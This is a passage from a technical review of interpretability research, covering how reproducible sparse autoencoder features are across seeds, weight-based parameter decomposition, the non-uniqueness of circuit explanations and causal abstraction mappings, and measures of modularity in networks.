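The dictionary also depends on the random seed, which sets the SAE's starting weights. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same model with the same data in the same order, varying only the seed. Because latents have no fixed order, they matched them across SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it separately on the encoder and decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared only if both pairings agreed and both similarities were at least 0.7. A match this close is very unlikely to be a coincidence, since in 768 dimensions the closest of 32,000 random directions to a given direction would typically have a similarity of only about 0.15.

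Two SAEs with about 32,000 latents, trained on the small model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Even with nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Latents that appeared in more runs had clearer meanings on average, but some unshared latents were also clear. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its best match in the other SAE, with a similarity of 0.10, was unrelated to law.

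Overlap also depends on the type of SAE. On GPT-2, ReLU SAEs and a variant called Gated SAEs, both trained with the L1 penalty, overlapped more than TopK SAEs. This fits earlier studies that found more than 90% agreement between small ReLU SAEs. Among TopK SAEs, overlap fell as Paulo and Belrose added latents or let more of them fire at once, and it rose with longer training. They conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up the activations, but not a list of the features the model really uses.

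Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked more closely at which features come back. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and compared decoder directions only, again with a threshold of 0.7. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. They also compared different types of SAE:

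| SAE type | Latents active per token | Variation explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 88% | 72% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.7% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity. The ReLU SAE was the most stable and the least accurate, so some of the progress in reconstruction has made features less reproducible. The size of this tradeoff depends on the architecture. When JumpReLU and TopK SAEs both explained 90% of the variation, 60% of the JumpReLU features were stable, compared with 50% of the TopK features.

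Removing unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones, even when four times as many were removed. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned substrings 39% of the time, against 11% for stable features, which more often responded to phrases and broader meanings. The low overlap is therefore less of a problem for explaining the model's main behaviour than for finding something rare, because unstable features also fire less often. With more training, their share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

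Training on too little data makes the features SAEs learn much less consistent, and the usual quality scores may not show it. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on less data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but in one set-up on Gemma-2-2B only 2% of the features strictly matched. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Evidently, two SAEs can reconstruct the same activations almost equally well from largely different features.

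### SAEs on untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether interpretability scores can distinguish good features from arbitrary ones, even if reconstruction scores can't. Their paper, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used a null model, a system in which the thing under study is known to be absent. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the trained weights with random numbers, so the networks had learned nothing. They then trained SAEs on the networks' activations in the usual way, had a language model describe each sampled latent, and measured how well the description predicted the tokens on which the latent fired.

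The latents from random networks often scored about as well as those from trained ones, particularly in the larger models. Scores fell almost to chance in only one variant, where the model kept its trained weights but each token got a fresh random vector every time it appeared. This suggests that the high scores depend on a token producing similar activations each time it appears. A random network still does this for "lion", so an SAE can find a latent for "lion" and describe it correctly, even though the description is about the text and the network has contributed very little.

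Heap and colleagues argue that a high average score doesn't show that an SAE has found anything the model learned, and they recommend routinely comparing against random networks. They do not conclude that SAEs fail on trained models. They also found a difference between random and trained networks that the standard scores don't reflect. Latents from random networks tended to fire on one or a few distinct tokens at every depth, while latents from later layers of trained networks fired on a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features.

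Reproducibility distinguishes trained models from randomly initialised ones better than description scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the feature descriptions could still score highly, but the share of stable features collapsed. The partial overlap between seeds in a trained model therefore reflects something the model learned in training.

### Can training make dictionaries agree?

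Several groups have tried to increase that overlap. Archetypal SAEs, one of the methods that Gerasimov and colleagues review, anchor each direction in the dictionary to typical examples in the data, which limits how much it drifts between runs. Other methods put the latents in a fixed order of importance or train on text that the model wrote itself. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, kept those that reappeared most reliably and briefly retrained the result. The new dictionary was more stable and explained nearly as much variation as an ordinary one.

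How much progress SAEs have made on consistency depends on how it is measured. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three measures: the average similarity between each latent and its best match, the fraction of latents for which that similarity exceeds 0.7, and the stricter rule that Paulo and Belrose used. The same pair of SAEs can look consistent on the first measure and much less consistent on the third.

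Consistency across training runs has the practical benefits that the 2025 position paper describes, but it doesn't show that the features are real. If several dictionaries fit the model equally well, a training rule that always picks the same one will make every run agree, even though that dictionary is no more correct than the others.

Agreement counts as discovery only if the best dictionary is identifiable, meaning that the data and the training objective leave only one candidate. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data will converge on the same features as both amounts grow, but they assume identifiability. Peng and colleagues try to derive it. They prove that if activations are sparse sums of atomic features, larger SAEs should recover more of those features, starting with the most common. This holds even for dictionaries too small to contain all the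 features, provided the researcher chooses a suitable level of sparsity.

They illustrate the reason with a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. In a very small vocabulary, the invented word "sidewalktree" would save effort. But to describe a tree in a field, the person would have to add a second invented word, "nosidewalk", which is no shorter than having separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk". Varied experience therefore favours the simpler words.

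Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. About 70% of the features in an SAE with roughly 4,000 latents had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,000 latents. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features, while principal components were mostly not shared. In some cases, a broad feature split into narrower ones as the dictionary grew, then reappeared alongside them in a still larger dictionary.

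This is the best evidence so far that at least some SAE features are more than products of one researcher's settings. It is compatible with the results on seeds, because 70% of 4,000 is about 2,800 features, or roughly 2% of the largest dictionary. A small set of common features could be stable while a much larger number vary from run to run. It is not yet known whether the activations inside a chatbot behave like the outputs of an embedding model.

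The uniqueness theorem behind this work also requires inputs that cover every combination of features. Leask and colleagues' coloured shapes fail this condition because no picture is both red and blue, so a dictionary of combined features such as "blue square" can compete with one of separate colours and shapes. Language is full of such exclusions. For example, a date falls on only one day of the week.

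Another reply is that the many dictionaries describe one structure at different resolutions. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing a size to suit the task, and Paulo and Belrose describe categories that researchers can keep dividing into smaller ones. This explains feature splitting, but not why two SAEs of the same size, and so the same resolution, learn different features.

### Curves and surfaces

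Two SAEs might disagree because they are describing a continuous shape rather than a set of separate directions. Hue, for example, runs in a circle from red through yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta back to red. Suppose a model represents hues as points evenly spread around a circle in a plane. Three latents 120 degrees apart can reconstruct every point exactly, with at most two active at once, and a researcher might label them "red", "green" and "blue". A second run could learn latents for yellow, cyan and magenta, which are the first three rotated by 60 degrees. These would reconstruct the same circle exactly, with the same average penalty. But each latent's closest counterpart in the other SAE would be 60 degrees away, with a cosine of 0.5, so by the 0.7 rule the two SAEs would share no latents.

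Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that this accounts for much of the instability in real SAEs. They use "manifold" to mean a curved shape with few dimensions, such as a loop or a bent sheet. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found that the days of the week lie around a loop and colours lie on a bowl-shaped surface. Moving the activations gradually from one value of a concept towards another changed the model's output smoothly, so these shapes affect behaviour.

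An SAE can describe such a shape in two ways. Ideally, a small fixed group of latents would span the space that contains it, and every point would be represented by all of them together. Alternatively, each latent could cover a different part of the shape. Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five types on Llama and found a mixture of the two, with more latents than the shape required and considerable redundancy. For calendar years, most of the SAEs had some latents that fired every ten years, tracking the last digit, and others that tracked the decade.

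This makes the latents' labels less informative. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a curve in a language model that arranges words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". The SAE latents that reconstruct this curve have automatic labels such as "Words beginning with 'Hor'", the word "correlation" and descriptions of the sides of triangles. None of the labels is about rhyme, and a reader going through them one by one would be unlikely to guess it.

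Gerasimov and colleagues studied a simpler version of the same problem, using artificial data made from 100 known features. Of these, 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Different SAEs reliably found the 80, but a feature from the plane reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the unstable features likewise occupied a region that was similar from seed to seed, but its effective size was roughly 450 to 500 of the model's 768 dimensions, far more than a plane's two. Some of the instability may come from different choices of axes within a shared space, but this experiment doesn't show that all of it does.

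If the shapes are the real parts, researchers can try to recover them by grouping latents. Bhalla and colleagues looked for latents that fire together, or avoid firing together, more than their individual rates would predict. This recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as a shape they hadn't been looking for that tracked the degree of uncertainty in scientific text. They call the method a workaround because latents that belong to several shapes make the groups less distinct.

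Replacing directions with shapes also leaves some of the original question open. Colour might be one surface, or a circle of hues combined with a line from dark to light. Both descriptions can cover the same points, so anyone using them still has to decide whether colour is one part or two.

### The strong feature hypothesis

A complete catalogue of features is possible in principle, whether features are directions or shapes, but there are reasons to doubt that one exists. Researchers have plenty of evidence that models represent many concepts as directions. The strong feature hypothesis is the much larger claim that a model represents everything it uses this way and that a person could understand each direction on its own. A long enough list of features would fully describe the model only if this larger claim were true.

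One difficulty is that concepts don't come in obvious units. "Dog" might be a simple concept or a summary of many breeds, and "greyhound" might be a simple concept or mean a dog with certain traits. If there were no fact about where to stop dividing concepts, we would expect features to split into finer ones.

Some parts of a computation may also have no meaning outside it. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, even though the counter corresponds to nothing in the program's input. If a language model contains variables like this, they would look meaningless under the usual method of labelling a latent, which is to read the text on which it fires. Even a correct label can fail to explain how the model recognised a feature. For example, a latent that fires on Arabic text shows that the model has recognised Arabic, but not whether it used the alphabet or the grammar.

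A system's behaviour can also reflect knowledge that isn't represented anywhere inside it. A chess program may choose one move over another because it searched thousands of continuations and that move scored higher. An investigator could find the value that records the choice, but there may be no activation that represents the reason for it. Similarly, bacteria behave in ways that help them reproduce, though nothing inside them represents reproduction as a goal.

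None of this shows that the strong hypothesis is false for any particular language model, and the size of the gap is hard to judge. The TopK SAEs in Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison left about a tenth of the variation in GPT-2's activations unexplained. That remainder could be rare features that a larger dictionary would find, or structure that no dictionary of this kind can express.

The doubt matters most for attempts to prove a model safe by listing its features. If a latent tracks deception and altering it changes the model's behaviour, it is valuable evidence even if the list is incomplete. The absence of such a latent is much weaker evidence, because the model might deceive people through a computation that doesn't involve a deception feature.

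## Circuits and weight components, and why several explanations can fit

SAEs decompose a model's activations, so they can pick up patterns that come from the data rather than the network. For example, SAEs have found latents for single tokens even in networks with random weights. Some researchers decompose the weights instead, because weights don't change with the input. Goodfire, where several of these researchers work, argues that reading a model's activations doesn't immediately explain the computations behind them.

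A layer that passes its input on unchanged does only one thing, but someone who replaces it with a transcoder can keep adding latents for finer and finer categories of input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* argues that weight components can't keep increasing in number like this, because they have to add up to the original matrix. Another, more practical reason to prefer weight components is that a transcoder replaces part of the network with functions of a different form. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* notes that this makes it hard to turn a finding into a precise edit of the weights, or to predict what the network will do on different data.

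Decomposing the weights still depends partly on data, because the methods below divide the weights according to which pieces the network needs on which inputs.

### How parameter decomposition works

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). APD treats all of a network's weights as one long list, θ, and looks for components *P*₁, …, *P*_C of the same length that add up to the original weights (θ = *P*₁ + … + *P*_C). Each input should need as few components as possible, and each component should be as simple as possible.

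The components have to add up to the original weights, because otherwise they could form a different network with the same behaviour. The network can use only a limited number of them at once, because otherwise every weight could count as a component. The components also have to be simple, because otherwise the whole network could count as a single component.

The conditions come from the principle that the shortest accurate description is best. Braun and colleagues point out that describing a network neuron by neuron is accurate but needlessly long. Suppose a model stores the fact that the sky is blue in many neurons across several layers. One component could contain all the relevant weights, and removing it should change nothing on inputs that don't use the fact.

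APD measures simplicity by rank. A rank-one matrix responds to its input along one direction and writes its result along one direction. Every weight matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces, and its rank is the smallest number of pieces that will do. APD repeats these steps over the training data:

1. Run the original network on an input, and use gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to the output.
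2. Add up the *k* components with the largest estimates, and run the network with only those weights.
3. Adjust the components so that this output moves closer to the original output, their sum moves closer to θ, and their rank falls.

This method has several drawbacks. Each component is as large as the whole network, so a hundred of them need a hundred times the memory. The researcher has to choose *k* without knowing how many components the network uses, and gradients are often a poor guide to the effect of removing a component.

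Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), developed by some of the same researchers, estimates importance from ablations instead. It divides each weight matrix *W* into rank-one pieces, which it calls subcomponents:

*W* ≈ **u**₁**v**₁ᵀ + **u**₂**v**₂ᵀ + … + **u**_C**v**_Cᵀ

Each piece multiplies its input by **v** and writes the result along **u**. There can be more pieces than the rank of the matrix, which allows for superposition. For every piece and every input, a small additional network predicts a causal importance *g* between 0 and 1. SPD then multiplies the piece by a mask:

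*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*)*r*

Here *r* is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with *g* = 1 always stays at full strength. With *g* = 0.8, the mask falls between 0.8 and 1, and with *g* = 0, between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the pieces so that the masked network gives the original output, and penalises high values of *g*. A piece can therefore have low importance only if the network still gives that output when the piece is partly or completely removed. Researchers later form full components by grouping pieces that the network uses together.

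Random masks also reveal pieces that cancel each other out. If one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the output unchanged, so a test that removed all the supposedly unused pieces at once would miss them. Removing only one changes the output by 5, so SPD should count both as important.

### Recovering known components

Researchers tested these methods on small networks whose components they could mostly work out in advance. One network squeezes five features into two dimensions, like the earlier example with three, and should have one component for each feature. SPD found all five, with a cosine similarity of 1.000 to the true directions and lengths within about 1% of the correct values. It did almost as well with 40 features in 10 dimensions. APD also found the right directions, but its components were about 10% too short.

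The next test added a middle layer that passed its input on unchanged. APD failed on this network. SPD found seven pieces, five for the features and two for the new layer, and two is the smallest number of pieces that can make up that layer's rank-two matrix.

A harder network had 50 neurons but had to compute 100 functions, each of the form *y* = *x* + ReLU(*x*). Both methods split the neurons' input matrix into 100 components, one for each function. APD also split the neurons' output matrix into 100 components, but SPD found 50 pieces that were active together and so formed a single rank-50 component.

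*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* acknowledges that either answer had seemed possible beforehand, so this part of the test had no known solution. It attributes APD's answer to a badly chosen *k*. The matrices' dimensions also support SPD's answer. The outgoing matrix takes input from 50 neurons, so it has room for at most 50 pieces that each respond to one function and stay at exactly zero for the others. The incoming matrix takes input from 1,000 dimensions and has room for all 100.

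Even here, SPD determines the rank-50 component but not how it divides into 50 pieces. The pieces can point in many different directions and still add up to the same matrix, as in the earlier example of two rotated neurons.

SPD's results also depend on how heavily it penalises importance. When the penalty was too weak, several pieces in the incoming matrix were active for the same function. When it was too strong, the rank-50 component split into roughly 100 pieces, about as many as APD had found, and the network's output became less accurate. The researchers later found that most of this splitting disappeared when they stopped masks from going slightly below zero. Some sensitivity to settings may therefore come from fixable flaws in the method, but a researcher who doesn't know the right answer could easily mistake the effects of such a flaw for real structure in the network.

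### From toy models to a language model

By May 2026, parameter decomposition had been applied to a complete but small language model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* introduced VPD, a successor to SPD, and tested it on a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. The Qwen3-32B model in Cammarata's audit is almost 500 times as large. VPD keeps SPD's random masks but also searches for the masks that degrade the model's output most. It divided 24 weight matrices into 38,912 pieces. The model used about 10,000 of them, and only about 205 were important at a typical token.

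The pieces reproduce the model well when all of them are present and less well when some are missing:

| Version of the model | Loss | Share of the original training needed to reach that loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces present | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks on less important pieces | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Reducing loss even slightly takes a lot of training at this stage. The last version predicts text only as well as the original did after 8% of its training, so the pieces it leaves out still matter.

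VPD did better than transcoders on feature splitting. The model used about the same number of pieces in runs that made between half and four times the standard number available, whereas transcoders used more latents as their dictionaries grew. VPD therefore removes one choice that affected SAE results, dictionary size, although it still has other settings.

The researchers also edited one piece so that the model completed emoticons as surprised faces. This is direct evidence that the piece influences behaviour as its label predicts. However, they had chosen an easy case, and conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects.

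### What a circuit explains

A list of parts doesn't explain how they work together. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) defines a circuit as a subset of a network's units and connections that contains at least one path from the input to the output. Researchers usually look for a small circuit that reproduces a behaviour, then try to explain what each unit does.

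A circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour without fully explaining it, as an example from the VPD experiments shows. After the words "The princess lost", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. A search for a small circuit found six pieces that were enough to predict "her". Some carried the information that a princess is female, and others detected the verb and made an object pronoun more likely. With only these six pieces switched on, the probability rose to 0.895.

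The researchers then kept the six pieces and searched for the most damaging way to remove some of the others, which lowered the probability of "her" to below 0.0005. A second search, which tested candidate circuits against such removals from the start, found a circuit of 150 pieces that kept the probability at 0.443. The six pieces can produce the right word on their own, but they leave out whatever prevents the rest of the model from producing other words. The larger circuit is also incomplete, since its prediction still weakens under the most damaging removals.

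In causal abstraction, an investigator starts with a simple algorithm, then looks for a mapping from the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables. The algorithm counts as an abstraction of the network if intervening on either one has the same effect as the matching intervention on the other.

The usual test swaps values between two runs. The investigator records the activations that supposedly represent a variable in a run on one input and substitutes them into a run on another. They then make the same swap in the algorithm and compare its output with the network's. The share of swaps on which the outputs agree is the interchange intervention accuracy. This test is stricter than matching behaviour, because many algorithms can give the right answers through different intermediate steps.

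### Two ways to compute XOR

XOR takes two inputs, *a* and *b*, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One circuit computes "*a* or *b*" (OR) and "*a* and *b*" (AND), and outputs 1 when OR is 1 and AND is 0. Another computes "*a* without *b*" and "*b* without *a*", and outputs 1 when at least one is 1.

Both circuits are right on all four inputs, so behaviour can't tell them apart. Removing one part at a time, by setting it to zero, sometimes can:

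| Input (*a*, *b*) | Normal output | Without OR | Without AND | Without "*a* without *b*" | Without "*b* without *a*" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

On (0, 0), no ablation changes the output of either circuit. On (1, 0), each circuit has one part that matters and one that doesn't, so an investigator who had found two unlabelled parts still couldn't tell which circuit they belonged to. Testing (0, 1) as well would distinguish the circuits, because the same part matters on both inputs in the OR-and-AND circuit, while a different detector matters on each input in the other circuit. Testing (1, 1) alone would also be enough, because removing a part changes the output only if that part is AND.

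Some swaps also reveal more than others. Suppose the investigator runs each circuit on (0, 0) but replaces the value of one part, OR in the OR-and-AND circuit and "*a* without *b*" in the detector circuit, with its value from a run on (1, 0). Both circuits then output 1. If the value comes from a run on (0, 1) instead, the OR-and-AND circuit still outputs 1, but the detector circuit outputs 0.

The decisive test is easy to find here because the investigator already knows which parts to change. In a trained network, the investigator has to find those parts first, and different choices of parts may support different conclusions about which algorithm the network uses.

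### Counting the explanations in a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR correctly on every input with the rest of the network removed. They then counted the ways to label each circuit's neurons as logic gates, consistently with the neurons' activations and with the labels of the neurons feeding into them. Circuits had about 536 such labelings on average, and 45,543 in total.

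One reason for these large numbers is that a neuron's activations don't determine where "off" ends and "on" begins. Suppose a neuron computes *a* + *b*, so its activations on the four inputs are 0, 1, 1 and 2. It looks like OR if 1 counts as "on", and like AND if only 2 does.

The swap test didn't single out one explanation either. Méloux and colleagues tried two of the 56 XOR algorithms they had listed and found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. Both algorithms had perfect mappings, so the test didn't determine which one the network used or where in the network it was.

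Increasing each hidden layer from two neurons to five raised the median number of labelled circuits from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one labelled circuit.

Circuits that differ by a single connection count as separate explanations, so there may be far fewer substantially different ones. These networks also had very simple tasks. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network to compute up to four logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates. A language model has to do vastly more, which might reduce the number further.

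But scale alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers contained 3,209 working circuits. Each of these, combined with all the earlier layers, is a working circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least that many.

### Matching almost any network to almost any algorithm

The mappings so far assigned each variable to a group of neurons. A variable might instead be spread across a mixture of neurons, so investigators often transform the activations into new coordinates before a swap and back afterwards. They usually use a rotation or something similar, and so assume that the network represents variables along straight directions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what would happen without this restriction.

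They proved that a network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for its task if five assumptions hold:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Every layer keeps enough information to distinguish all the inputs.
- At every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's steps.
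- The network performs the task correctly.

The proof applies to swaps between values that actual inputs can produce. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, transformers with randomly initialised weights almost certainly keep all their inputs distinct. They acknowledge that the assumptions that inputs stay distinct and that every output can be reached may not hold in some networks.

XOR shows how such a match is possible. Suppose one layer copies *a* and *b*, and the rest of the network outputs the absolute difference between them, rounded to 0 or 1. No unit in the copying layer computes OR or AND, but an investigator transforms the layer's two activations into two new coordinates and labels them "OR" and "AND". Each of the four inputs has a different value on each coordinate, so swapping coordinate values between inputs can produce 4 × 4 = 16 combinations.

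Four of these combinations occur without any swap and already give the right output. For each of the other 12, the investigator can design the transformation so that it maps back to a pair of activations that gives the output the OR-and-AND algorithm requires. Many pairs work, because any two equal numbers give 0 and any two numbers that differ by 1 give 1. The algorithm then passes every swap test. A different transformation, built in the same way, lets the two-detector algorithm pass every test on the same layer.

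Sutter and colleagues found that training can produce such transformations in practice. In their task, a sentence introduces two people, one of whom then gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. They tested an algorithm with one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. With a flexible enough transformation, the algorithm matched Pythia language models with random weights, even though these models couldn't do the task. The match was 100% accurate at every size they tried, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Much of the solution must therefore have come from the transformation.

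Accuracy was low when the names in the test sentences differed from those used to train the transformation. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect transformation exists, and Sutter and colleagues describe the one in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting. In a separate task about whether pairs of inputs were equal, one of their three algorithms stayed at about 50% accuracy even with a nonlinear transformation, which they attribute to its limited capacity.

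### Which restrictions restore uniqueness?

The most direct reply is to allow only linear transformations, which rules out both false matches in the copying layer. Moving the value of OR from (1, 1) into (0, 0) should give 1, and the reverse swap should give 0. Under a linear transformation, the two resulting pairs of activations must add up to (1, 1). The difference between the two numbers is then the same size in both pairs, so both swaps give the same output and the algorithm fails. The detector algorithm fails in the same way for swaps between (1, 0) and (0, 1).

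Linear transformations also tracked what Pythia had learned more closely than more flexible ones did. The largest model began to do the naming task after about 3,000 training steps, and linear accuracy rose along with the model's performance. The most flexible transformation was nearly perfect throughout training. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but can't formally justify preferring the linear result. Linear accuracy was also sometimes higher than the model's own.

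This restriction rules out finding any variable that the network represents nonlinearly. It also doesn't guarantee a unique mapping. Méloux and colleagues assigned variables only to groups of neurons, without mixing them at all, and still found 159 perfect mappings.

Another option is to prefer the shortest explanation, which is the idea behind parameter decomposition. In the network with five features in two dimensions, SPD recovered the same components from different random seeds, so the preference did lead to a single explanation there. But it is hard to decide how to measure length. If "and not" counts as one gate, the OR-and-AND circuit and the detector circuit each have three gates. If "not" counts separately, the first has four and the second has five. Counting units didn't identify a single explanation in Méloux and colleagues' experiments, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*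 acknowledges that there is no principled general measure of how simple a piece of a network is.

More demanding tests can eliminate explanations without relying on a measure of length. Testing on new names showed that the transformations were overfitted, and damaging ablations showed flaws in the six-piece circuit. Such tests can also rule out a decomposition that is really a lookup table, with a separate component for each input, built to reproduce the right output on that input alone. Each output would be correct if all the other components were switched off, but leaving some of them on would usually ruin it, because they have nothing to do with how the network works.

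A test can also be too demanding. A network with many circuits in superposition receives a little interference from each inactive one, and normally most of it cancels out. An adversarial search could remove only the inactive circuits that push the output down. The rest would then push it up, and the test would reject a good decomposition. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* suggests testing the ablations that someone might realistically perform, but does not settle how much robustness is enough. VPD's decomposition holds up moderately well when the search for damaging masks runs for 20 steps, but fails badly at 160.

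Testing explanations on more inputs helps only if some inputs remain untested. XOR has four possible inputs, and Méloux and colleagues' surviving explanations had already passed on all of them. Their results with several logic gates suggest that broader tasks reduce the number of explanations, but the decline levelled off after four gates, when having a single explanation was still not the norm.

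The remaining option is to accept several explanations. Méloux and colleagues note that this may be enough for someone who only wants to predict or control a network. How much is lost depends on how the explanations differ. The 50 pieces of SPD's rank-50 component can point in different directions without changing what the whole component does, so an explanation loses little by leaving those directions unspecified. But only one of the two XOR circuits has an AND part whose removal would change the output on (1, 1), so anyone planning to remove that part would need to know which circuit the network had.

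## Modules and how to measure them

A circuit explains one behaviour, so a full account of an agent would need many circuits. A module is usually larger, and it performs its function in many behaviours. If a network had a few dozen modules that could be studied one at a time, researchers might explain much of what it does without first settling which neurons or features are fundamental.

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) describes the property that would make this possible. Simon called a system nearly decomposable if interactions within its parts are much stronger than interactions between them. His example is a building whose outer walls insulate perfectly, whose walls between rooms insulate well, and whose partitions between cubicles in the same room insulate poorly. Suppose one room has cubicles at 26°C and 14°C, and another has cubicles at 12°C and 8°C. After a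 few hours, each room will be close to its own average, 20°C or 10°C, almost regardless of the other room. After a few days, the whole building will be close to 15°C.

Over short periods, each part behaves almost independently. Over long periods, it depends on the other parts only through a summary of them, such as a room's average temperature. The building would still end up at 15°C if half of the first room had started at 21°C and the other half at 19°C. Once the temperature within each room has evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to measure it.

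Simon thought nearly decomposable systems were common in nature, though few conceivable systems have the property. Near decomposability is also a matter of degree, and the parts of a system are less independent over longer periods. This could make AI agents harder to explain, because the effects of an interaction too weak to notice in the choice of one token might add up over thousands of steps.

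### Fodor's stricter idea of a module

The philosopher Jerry Fodor set a stricter standard for mental modules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists his nine features, which include speed, automatic operation, a restricted subject matter and characteristic patterns of breakdown. To count as a module, a system must have most of them to an appreciable degree. The most important is informational encapsulation, which means the system can use only its input and its own store of information while it works. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even to someone who has just measured them. The visual system apparently can't use what the person knows.

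Encapsulation is about which information crosses a boundary, whereas near-decomposability is about how strongly the parts on either side interact. A part that receives only one yes-or-no signal from outside interacts weakly with the rest of the system, but that signal might still change everything the part does.

Fodor applied his idea to perception and language, and did not think reasoning or planning was modular. Some later theorists argued that the whole mind is modular, while critics doubt that even perception is encapsulated. For example, people who see one flash while hearing two beeps often report two flashes. Every layer of a transformer reads from the same residual stream, so any encapsulation would have to come from training rather than from the design.

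AI researchers have mostly tested another of Fodor's features, dissociability, meaning that damage to one system has little or no effect on others. For example, some people with brain injuries lose the ability to recognise faces, and others lose colour vision, though they are otherwise cognitively normal.

### Graph modularity

One way to look for modules is to ignore what a network does and examine only its connections. Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009), in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts*, give the usual score for a division of a network into *k* modules:

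*Q* = Σᵢ [*e*ᵢ/*m* − (*d*ᵢ/2*m*)²]

Here *m* is the number of connections in the whole network, and *e*ᵢ is the number inside module *i*. *d*ᵢ is the sum of the number of connections at each node in the module. The first term is the share of connections that fall inside the module. The second is the share we would expect if the connections were random but each node kept the same number.

Take two triangles joined by one edge, which makes seven connections. Each triangle has three connections inside it, and its nodes have 2, 2 and 3 connections, so *d* = 7. Treating each triangle as a module gives

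*Q* = 2 × [3/7 − (7/14)²] ≈ 0.36

Putting all six nodes in one module gives a score of 0. Moving one of the two joined nodes into the other triangle's module gives about 0.12. The score is therefore higher for the division most people would choose.

In larger networks it doesn't always do so. Good and colleagues describe a ring of 24 tight groups, each with five nodes and a single connection to the next group. Treating every group as a module scores 0.8674, but merging neighbouring groups in pairs scores slightly higher, at 0.8712. Near-ties are also common. In a network with 20 such groups, merging two of them lowers the score by at most 0.005, and there are at least 524,288 ways to combine the groups. Many of these score much worse, but plenty are close to the best. In three real metabolic networks, high-scoring divisions differed in what the largest modules contained. A high *Q* therefore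 doesn't show that a set of modules is unique.

### Connections, responses and functions

Researchers use "module" for at least three different things. A structural module is a group of units that are densely connected to one another and have few connections to the rest of the network. Some researchers use the word for selective units, which respond more strongly to one task or kind of input than to another. A functional module is a part that a network needs for one function and not for others, and the standard evidence for it is a double dissociation.

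A double dissociation is better evidence of separate modules than a single one. If removing part A harms arithmetic but not spelling, arithmetic may just be harder, so that any damage would affect it first. That explanation fails if removing part B harms spelling but not arithmetic.

Structure is a poor guide to function. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) built networks from two groups of 100 neurons and gave each group a different handwritten digit. The network had to output one digit if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. Each group could therefore specialise in its own digit and send the other group only whether that digit was odd or even. They varied the number of connections between the groups from 1 to 10,000 in each direction and measured each group's specialisation in three ways.

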